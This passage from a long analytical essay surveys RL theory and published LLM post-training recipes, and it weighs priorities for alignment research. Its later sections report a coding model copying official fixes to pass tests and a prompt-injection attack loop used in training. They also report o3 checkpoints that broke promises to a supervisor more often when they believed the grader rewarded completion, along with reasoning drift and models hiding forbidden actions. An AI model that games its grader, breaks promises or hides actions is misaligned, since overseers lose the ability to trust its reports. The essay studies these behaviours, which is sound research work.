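Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what it aims at instead. Write z for the ratio π_{t+1}/π_t. With unlimited samples, their solution is equivalent to

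log z + c · z = (r − average reward)/τ,

where the number c makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same mixture of a ratio and its logarithm as χPO, and Xu and colleagues prove that the update is the exact optimum of an objective with both a KL and a χ² penalty. The weight of the χ² penalty depends on the current success rate and doesn't vanish as τ approaches zero. In the example, the exact mirror descent update would raise the share of correct answers from 1% to 99.99998% in one step, while the approximate one aims for 38%.

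The Kimi update's shortcut for a quantity that nobody could estimate thus adds the penalty that Huang and colleagues had derived from pessimism, but it doesn't give the same protection. χPO measures distance from the policy that generated the comparison data, where the reward estimates are reliable. The Kimi update measures it from the latest policy, so over many steps a policy can still move far into regions where a reward model is wrong. Its penalty guards against noise in small groups of responses. The experiments checked mathematical answers exactly, so there was no reward model to exploit.

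Those experiments used each batch for 16 updates. With the approximation at its best setting of τ, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.6% on AIME 2024 and 2025, against 13.8% with GRPO and 18.5% with on-policy training, which took 4.6 times as long per token. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% with the approximation, 32.2% with GRPO, and 44.0% with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses ratios for whole responses. Regression with the estimated log Z was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger τ, so the approximation seems to be responsible for the stability.

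In *Bellman Policy Optimization*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply mirror descent to individual tokens, which would normally require a value network. They avoid one by noting that a token's advantage is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it. When these advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final reward minus the expected reward for the prompt, which the group's average reward estimates. They prove that the resulting objective has the same optimum as token-level mirror descent.

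The loss they actually train with requires several further approximations and is close to GRPO's, but it uses a different ratio. This ratio is the old probability of not choosing the token divided by the new one, (1 − old)/(1 − new), plus a little smoothing. Before smoothing, it is 1.01 for the token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 and 0.05 for the one that fell from 0.99 to 0.80. The usual clip range then allows the first change and, if the advantage is negative, blocks the second, as DPPO was designed to do.

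With all other settings equal, the method reached a peak of 50.5% on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026, compared with 46.4% for DPPO and 39.5% for GRPO. CISPO, which caps the importance weights but never blocks an update, beat DPPO with 47.4%, although it had often been unstable in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A later collapse doesn't lower a method's peak score, so this ranking is weak evidence of which method a developer could safely leave running.

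## What published training recipes use

Most of the experiments described so far compared a method with its rivals on one or two small models, and the method's inventors usually ran them. A company that releases a large model has to pick one recipe, and its technical report usually describes part of that recipe. This section covers reports from 2024 to 2026 on models from Meta, Google, Apple, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and DeepSeek.

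### Recipes built around preferences

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training. In each round, people compared responses from recent models, and the developers trained a reward model on the comparisons. They used it to pick the best of several responses for supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons. These came from the best models of earlier rounds, so they resembled what the current policy would write. This is the argument for using on-policy data, though the developers did not support it with a theorem.

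Meta also added a supervised term to the DPO loss, computed on the preferred responses and weighted by 0.2. Liu, Lu and colleagues had derived the same term from pessimism about two months earlier. Meta's reasons were more practical: the term kept the formatting of responses intact and stopped the probability of preferred responses from falling. Meta credits earlier fixes by Pang and colleagues and Pal and colleagues.

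Meta and Google both averaged the weights of several reward models. Meta averaged models at every stage, and Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 cites WARM. Of all the recipes, these two come closest to using a reward ensemble, but a merged model can't supply an uncertainty penalty.

Apple's 2024 report has the most explicit link to theory. Its algorithm replaces PPO's clipping with mirror descent, keeps a KL penalty towards the reference policy, and compares each response with the others to the same prompt, as RLOO does. Apple also collected human comparisons in repeated rounds, using responses from a committee of models trained by different methods. The committee resembles the enhancer, the second sampler in Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, although Apple didn't choose it by measuring uncertainty. Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), again lists supervised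 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning now runs on an asynchronous platform, so some responses come from slightly old weights.

*Olmo 3* uses DPO as a stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers say they keep it because the contrast within each pair of responses teaches the model things that supervised training doesn't, and because it prepares the model for the reinforcement learning that follows. They cite Geng and colleagues, whose work is mainly experimental.

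### Merging specialists with on-policy distillation

Several of the newest recipes train a set of specialists and then combine them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the process in unusual detail:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses.
2. A single reinforcement learning run with GRPO, covering tasks from programming and web search to chat and safety, with 16 responses per prompt.
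3. Separate training of more than ten teachers, each for one area, such as software engineering, office work or chat.
4. A short warm-up, in which the student gets light supervised training on data like that used to train the teachers.
5. On-policy distillation. The student responds to prompts from every area, and the teacher for that area scores each token.
6. A second round, with some new teachers trained from the improved student and others reused.

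The developers justify step 3 by saying that a mixed run gives each area only a few examples per batch, which weakens the training signal as the number of areas grows. They don't cite accumulating errors, the usual argument for on-policy distillation.

Step 5 combines imitation learning with the policy improvement bound by using the teacher's score for a token, log p_teacher − log p_student, as the advantage in PPO's clipped objective. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.4. With the usual clip range of 0.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient once the student's probability for it passes 12%. A second ratio corrects for responses generated with older weights, and a mask removes some tokens from the loss.

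The warm-up made a large difference on two of the three benchmarks that NVIDIA used to test it.

| Benchmark | Student before distillation | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE (difficult academic questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

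NVIDIA's developers think that without the warm-up, the student writes text that the teacher would rarely produce, so the teacher's scores become unreliable. Zhao, Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the overlap between student and teacher. The comparison doesn't quite establish NVIDIA's explanation, because supervised training on a strong model's office work could raise the GDPVal score by itself. The table has no score for the student after the warm-up alone, which would be needed to check this.

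After two rounds, distillation had closed only a sixth of the gap between student and teacher on HLE. The teacher for this area had learned from a large set of solutions, written by DeepSeek's model, that the student had never seen. If the student almost never writes such a solution, the teacher has nothing useful to score. Poor coverage limits exploration bonuses in the same way, and a token-level signal from a better model doesn't remove that limit.

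*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows the same general plan. The developers trained a specialist model for each area with GRPO, then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for their previous model. Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's on Nemotron-Cascade 2 also describe distillation from several teachers, and outside research notes on Kimi K3 list nine specialists merged in this way. Google had used on-policy distillation to train a small model with a large one for Gemma 2 in 2024, and Alibaba did the same for the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025. Alibaba found that it gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computation.

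The companies use different losses. NVIDIA scores only the token that the student wrote. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens 70% and 30%, and the teacher gives them 50% each. The reverse KL divergence is 0.08. A single sampled token scores −0.34 if it is the first and +0.51 if it is the second. These scores average −0.08 over many samples, but they are much noisier.

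NVIDIA also tried matching the teacher's full distribution, or just its most likely tokens, and got worse results on some agent tasks. It suspects that this constrains the model too strongly where the teacher is unreliable. But if the full-distribution version and NVIDIA's main method both use reverse KL, their gradients at a given point in the text are the same on average, apart from clipping and masking. The explanation is therefore more plausible if the full-distribution version used a different divergence, or if truncating to the most likely tokens caused the worse results.

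### Which ideas appear

The table lists the recipes that include each idea. "No example" means only that none of the recipes described here includes it.

| Idea | Recipes | Reason or source given by the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-averaged reward model | Llama 3, Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 cites WARM |
| Uncertainty penalty on the reward | No example | |
| KL penalty towards the reference policy | Apple 2024; Llama 3 and *Olmo 3* through DPO | Part of the standard objective |
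| Supervised term in DPO | Llama 3 | Protects formatting and the probability of preferred responses; cites Pang and Pal |
| Exploration bonus | No example | |
| Repeated rounds of preference training | Llama 3, Apple 2024, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (chat teacher) | Newer data fit the current policy; each round reveals weaknesses to fix |
| On-policy distillation | Gemma 2, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, *DeepSeek-V4* | Merges specialists, or trains small models cheaply |
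| Clipping | *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, *DeepSeek-V4* (through GRPO) | Keeps training stable when responses are slightly old |
| Mirror descent | Apple 2024, Kimi K1.5 and K2 | An alternative to PPO's clip |

Published training recipes commonly use the ideas about where the data come from and how far one update may go, but rarely those that require an estimate of uncertainty about the reward. A plausible reason is that sampling from the current policy and clipping a ratio need no new model, whereas an ensemble needs several. The experiments also gave little sign that disagreement within an ensemble identifies the errors that matter.

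NVIDIA's recipe does address uncertainty in another form, by training one teacher to decline questions when it was unsure of the answer. The developers adjusted this teacher's reward during training to balance accuracy against invented answers. The student's score on a test of avoiding invented answers rose from 46.3 before distillation to 78.7 after. This makes the model cautious about facts, but it doesn't protect the training from errors in the reward.

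*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used no new algorithm to post-train its September 2026 model. The developers reused the established sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and made all their substantive changes to the data. They built automated systems to produce tasks and environments for agents, then trained on more of them. The team evidently did not consider a better loss function its most pressing need.

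### How verifiable rewards changed the problem

Pessimism became attractive for language models because the reward was an estimate. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the estimate with a program that checks the answer against a known solution or runs tests on the code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Huang and colleagues show that a reward model can overrate a policy by at most about √C · ε, where C measures coverage and ε is the typical reward error. If the checker is exactly right, ε is zero, so the policy is not overrated however far it moves, and a KL or χ² penalty has no reward error to guard against. Training still has to find correct responses and update the policy safely from a limited number of samples. Coverage, clipping and mirror descent are all relevant to those problems, which helps explain why they are still in use.

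An exact checker can still reward the wrong behavior. NVIDIA trained its software engineering teacher model to fix bugs in code repositories, with rewards based on hidden tests. A repository's history could contain the official fix, so the model could pass the tests by looking it up. The developers deleted all later versions from the repository so that no command could recover them, and blocked commands that would fetch them from the internet.

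None of the pessimistic methods would have done this. Suppose that on a hard task the reference policy finds a genuine fix 0.1% of the time and copies the official one 1% of the time. Both pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, so a KL penalty keeps the ratio of copies to genuine fixes at 10 to 1 for every β. As β approaches zero, the policy copies the official fix 91% of the time. An ensemble of checkers running the same tests would agree, so an uncertainty penalty would subtract nothing. The trained policy copies more often than it solves the task exactly when the reference policy does, which is likely on the hardest tasks.

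Gains on checkable tasks may also come with losses elsewhere. According to *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter version with the longest reinforcement learning run scored 78.1 on AIME 2025 and 93.8 on following precise instructions, up 7.4 and 13.2 points from the DPO stage. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it scored 69.1, down 9.5 points. A program can check the answers on the first two benchmarks, while the third depends on a language model's preferences. The drop doesn't prove that the model became less helpful, because it may reflect a change of style that the judge scored lower, and the run also included some chat tasks.

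### Judges for the remaining tasks

A program can't check whether advice is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers still need a learned reward model for such tasks, and the policy can exploit its weaknesses. NVIDIA's developers observed that larger and more capable policies do this more often, especially when the reward model is smaller than the policy. They had already switched to a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. This helped, but many failures remained.

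The developers responded by training a bigger judge on more data. They built it from their largest model and trained it to predict a score for each response and a ranking of the two. Gao and colleagues' scaling results support this choice, which reduces ε everywhere instead of identifying where ε is large. The developers also ran several rounds of preference training for the chat teacher, using internal benchmarks after each round to find weaknesses and collecting data to address them. Because the judge can follow written principles, they could change what it rewarded without retraining it. The developers' choices therefore add some outside information between rounds that a fixed reward model in a loop can't provide.

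DeepSeek went further and dropped conventional reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the policy itself grades responses against written criteria, and that reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. The developers report highly robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. The theory of ensembles suggests caution, because a network that both writes and grades is likely to produce the same styles it overrates, and there is no second judge to disagree with it. But the judge also improves as the policy does, so it can't fall behind in the way that NVIDIA described. Comparing the scores with fresh human judgments throughout a run would show which effect is larger.

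Some safety training can use a checker too. NVIDIA trained one teacher to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent reads. An attacking model kept rewriting each hidden instruction until a smaller model followed it, and only the successful attacks went into the training set. A program then checked whether the agent had called the tool the attacker chose with the arguments the attacker chose. This check needs no learned reward and leaves little doubt about whether an attack worked, but as described it would also pass an agent that called the tool with slightly different arguments.

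### Technical reports as evidence

Developers may use a component that their report doesn't mention. Some reports also leave details to earlier ones. DeepSeek's developers state that they kept a later model's GRPO settings close to those of earlier work. The loss in the DeepSeek-V3 report contains a KL penalty, so the later model may have had one too, but this is an inference. NVIDIA similarly refers readers to a previous report for the changes that stabilize its GRPO runs. Released code may also be incomplete. NVIDIA acknowledges in its *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* that the public version doesn't fully reproduce the reinforcement learning stage.

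The sample also skews towards companies that publish model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the algorithms behind their strongest models. Any of them could be using reward ensembles or exploration bonuses, so the absence of these methods from open recipes is only weak evidence about closed ones.

The reports also don't usually isolate the effect of one choice. The warm-up experiment is an exception. More often, a report gives scores before and after a whole stage in which the data, rewards and algorithm all changed. In research on verifiable rewards, the Olmo 3 developers warn, training on meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as training on correct ones if the evaluation problems were already in the model's earlier training data. They therefore released a version of their data with such overlaps removed. Much of a recipe also comes from trial and error. The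 Olmo 3 developers spent about nine of the 56 days needed for their 32-billion-parameter model on post-training, running each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings.

Citations can understate or overstate a theory's influence. For on-policy distillation, DeepSeek and NVIDIA both cite a 2025 article by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells tools for training models. They also benefited from a theorem about driving games, but didn't need to cite it because Agarwal and colleagues had already applied its argument to language models. Meta's use of a supervised term in Llama 3 could look like a success for theory, since the term can be derived from pessimism, but the developers got it from people who had noticed that the probability of good answers was falling.

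## What the record can say about research priorities

Someone deciding which alignment research to fund could use this history to argue for opposite conclusions. PPO descends from a 2002 theorem and on-policy distillation from a 2010 one, which looks like a reason to pay for more theory. Uncertainty penalties and exploration bonuses follow the theory more closely, yet they are missing from the major published recipes, which looks like a reason to pay for less. Both arguments infer the value of future theory from how often developers adopted past theory, and both need four premises:

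1. The theory caused the change in practice.
2. The known cases are representative of theoretical work in general.
3. Future alignment problems will resemble past ones.
4. Adoption by developers is a good measure of value.

### Which came first

Dates are a cheap test of causation.

| Idea | Theoretical result | Early use |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the size of each policy update | 2002 | 2019, GPT-2 trained with PPO |
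| Training a learner on its own behaviour | 2010 | 2023, on-policy distillation |
| KL penalty as a form of pessimism | 2023 | 2017, music generation |
| Comparing the current policy's responses | 2023 | 2017, robots and Atari games |

In the last two rows, the theory explained an existing practice. The supervised term in DPO is similar, since Meta took it from practitioners.

Where a theorem did come first, its influence depends on what engineers would have done without it. PPO clearly descends from Kakade and Langford's bound, but training without a clip or penalty failed so visibly on one robot task that somebody would probably have looked for a remedy anyway. The theorem may have saved years of searching or only months. DPO is a stronger case for theory because its loss comes directly from the derivation, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found that loss by trial and error.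 However, DPO took an exact algebraic result from theory, not a guarantee about learning from limited data.

### Which cases get counted

Tracing famous methods back to their origins turns up only successes. Starting from ideas that researchers tried to turn into training methods is better because it includes failures, but it still leaves out the theorems that nobody tried to use. Nobody has counted the real numbers, but suppose researchers turn 10 of 300 theorems into training methods and developers adopt 3. The success rate is then 30% among the theorems that became methods and 1% among all 300.

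The cases are also less independent than they look. Foster, for instance, co-wrote the XPO paper, the paper on the limits set by the base model, and the paper on behaviour cloning.

Counting the theoretical results used in practice undervalues recent ones, because a result can take years to find a use. By 2015, nobody had used Kakade and Langford's 2002 theorem to train a language model on preferences, so anyone counting then would have judged it a failure for that purpose. But much of that delay came from waiting for language models worth training, so it is a poor guide to how fast a theorem about today's models would spread. DPO, by contrast, was part of a widely copied open recipe within the year it appeared.

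### What adoption leaves out

Developers adopt methods that need few resources and raise the scores they track. The strong–weak preference pairs used for Olmo 3 did both, so anyone judging methods by adoption would count them as a success, even though Blank and colleagues traced a rise in sycophancy mainly to those pairs.

A proof that rules out a method may save a team months of work, but its influence won't be visible in a training recipe. Afrin and Shihab's result about shared errors in ensembles is one example. A more recent example is about language drift, the odd and seemingly nonsensical wording that appears in the written reasoning of models trained with verifiable rewards. Drift matters for safety because developers read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that training with verifiable rewards permits unlimited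 drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning doesn't, and that no method can constrain the drift without also constraining expected reward. In the paper's experiments, drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that their base models couldn't already do.

If the proof applies to real training runs, developers can stop looking for a remedy that doesn't lower the reward. They would still need to know the size of the reduction, because the proof doesn't distinguish a constraint that lowers the reward by 0.1% from one that lowers it by 30%, and a company might gladly accept the smaller loss.

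Impossibility results can also mislead. For instance, a developer would have been wrong to conclude that Li, Oh and Li's lemma about empty exploration bonuses rules out SELM, XPO and VPO. A negative theorem is useful only if its assumptions match the method people would otherwise have tried.

### Problems that may be new

The premise that future problems will resemble past ones is the weakest of the four. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk, Lambert (2026) says that training recipes changed shape more in the past year than in the three years before. He cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most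 current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. If that is right, success with current models is limited evidence about the methods later models will need.

Most of the reinforcement learning theory applied to language models addresses one problem, which is that reward estimates are unreliable where data are scarce. Two other problems are at least as important for alignment. The reward can be biased in a way that more data does not correct, and the model can learn to target the reward process itself.

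### When the reward is systematically wrong

Write the reward used in training as r = r* + b, where r* is the true reward and b is a systematic error, such as a liking for lists. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the trained policy scores within δ of some target policy under r. Then, in true reward,

shortfall ≤ δ + E_trained[b] − E_target[b].

More comparisons from the same annotators shrink δ but do not change the other two terms. If b adds 0.5 to every list, and the trained policy writes lists 50% of the time while the target does so 8% of the time, those two terms add up to 0.21 however many comparisons are collected.

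Pessimism gives some protection even here. Huang and colleagues' argument about ordinary errors also applies to b. Under a χ² penalty, the policy can therefore gain at most about B²/(4β) from b, net of the penalty, where B is the root-mean-square size of b on the reference policy's responses. With B = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this bound is about 0.05.

The difficulty is choosing β. For a given target, the best β in χPO's bound is proportional to the estimation error, which falls as comparisons accumulate. A developer who collects a hundred times as many comparisons and follows the theorem would cut β tenfold, and the limit on what the policy can gain from the systematic error would rise tenfold, to 0.5. So a developer who suspects that annotators share a bias has good reason to keep β higher than the theorem recommends. The developer can't use the theorem to decide how much higher, because the comparisons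 don't reveal B.

### When the model aims at the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if it represents the grader (whatever scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model can give the same responses as a model that shares the developers' aims. The bandit theorems describe a policy only by its response probabilities, averaged over the training prompts, so they can't distinguish the two models. Coverage doesn't help, because it concerns responses to the same prompt, not what happens on prompts unlike those in training.

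To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
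3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize that as a test. The models were checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 run that included capabilities training but no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

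| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on evaluations. When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the later one looked more honest.

The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when its preference conflicted with that of users or developers, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, this version shifted 86 percentage points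 towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), limits its claims to the kinds of task tested and acknowledges that some unnoticed difference between the documents might favour one party. The fine-tuning also made the early checkpoint break fewer promises under both beliefs, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model and training run, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

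Even one clear case is a problem for the guarantees. Højmark and colleagues point out that a perfect grader wouldn't be enough, because the model could still behave badly where nobody is grading. Even if r is exactly right and δ is zero, a bound on the shortfall under r covers only the training prompts, and it doesn't constrain which of two equally rewarded policies training will find.

### Guarantees, iteration and the study of training

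Researchers who want guarantees from learning theory can reply that existing theorems are a starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun call for "a principled statistical framework" for preference training, and their agenda includes experimental design, annotator disagreement and robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds outside researchers in fields including learning theory.

Theory can also address which policy training finds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning moves from simple policies to more complex ones, and tests this on an agent looking for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way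 if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Its shortfall in reward dropped in steps as a measure of the policy's complexity rose. An agent stopped at the middle stage would look competent whenever the cheese was in the corner. Research on reward-seeking needs results of this kind, but a gridworld agent is far simpler than o3.

Some researchers favor empirical iteration, judging methods by whether they work on real models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) take this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which concerns the study of how networks work internally. Their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for safety, and it measures progress by empirical feedback. The recent history of training recipes mostly supports this approach. DeepSeek's latest gains, for example, came from better data with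 an unchanged algorithm. But iteration works only if the feedback is accurate, and a reward-seeking model can mislead researchers by doing well on the tests that provide it.

A third group wants theory based on what happens in training runs. Apollo Research tests models for deception, but *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that it now puts evaluations second because they can't show what the next generation of models will do. In December, Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduced trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but the broader agenda is the Apollo authors' alone.

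*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of such measurements. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. Selection is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. Transmission is the change in the trait from parent to offspring. Suppose 10% of a model's responses mention the grader, and these are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If training reweights responses in proportion to how often they are correct, the share that mention the grader rises from 10% to 11.8% in one round, even if mentioning the grader does nothing to make a response correct.

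The researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO for 20 steps and tracked three features of its internal activity. They held each response's trait scores fixed so that any change came from selection. Each feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction in which it later moved, but not how far or by what path. The equation is an identity, so its agreement with the data is a weak test. A much stronger test would be whether early correlations predict later traits across many runs, which three features in one run can't show.

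The group's boldest prediction is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* finds this in a toy model, where reasoning about the reward is useful in every environment. With enough diversity, such reasoning prevails however improbable it is at the start. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If so, broadening the training data, a standard remedy for narrow misbehaviour, could make reward-seeking worse. Developers could test this by training the same model on few and many environments and measuring the grader gap in each case.

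### An 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team recently faced a similar choice. It had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some newer basic research. The main reason is urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

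An 18-month limit would have excluded both of the older theorems behind today's training methods. Whether that matters depends on how soon the results are needed. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that it becomes too late for new research to help. A result 18 months away then has a 72% chance of arriving in time, and one 13 years away has a 5.5% chance, so the slower result would have to be 13 times as useful to have the same expected value. If the yearly chance is 5%, the factor is only 1.8. People who agree about the value of theory may therefore still disagree about horizons because they disagree about how much time is left.

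A short horizon can also lead researchers to abandon a problem just before it becomes easier. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks are less tangled than researchers assumed. In his audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds up, understanding a whole network may be much more feasible than it seemed, though Africa calls this a working hypothesis and its most optimistic version highly speculative.

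The case for short-term research is also stronger for a single team than for the whole field. A team inside a company can study new models and failures that outsiders can't access, so it makes sense for that team to work on them. But if every group reasons this way, nobody does the long-term research. Lambert thinks this has already happened in post-training, where the open literature has long had large gaps in ideas that will matter in five years or more.
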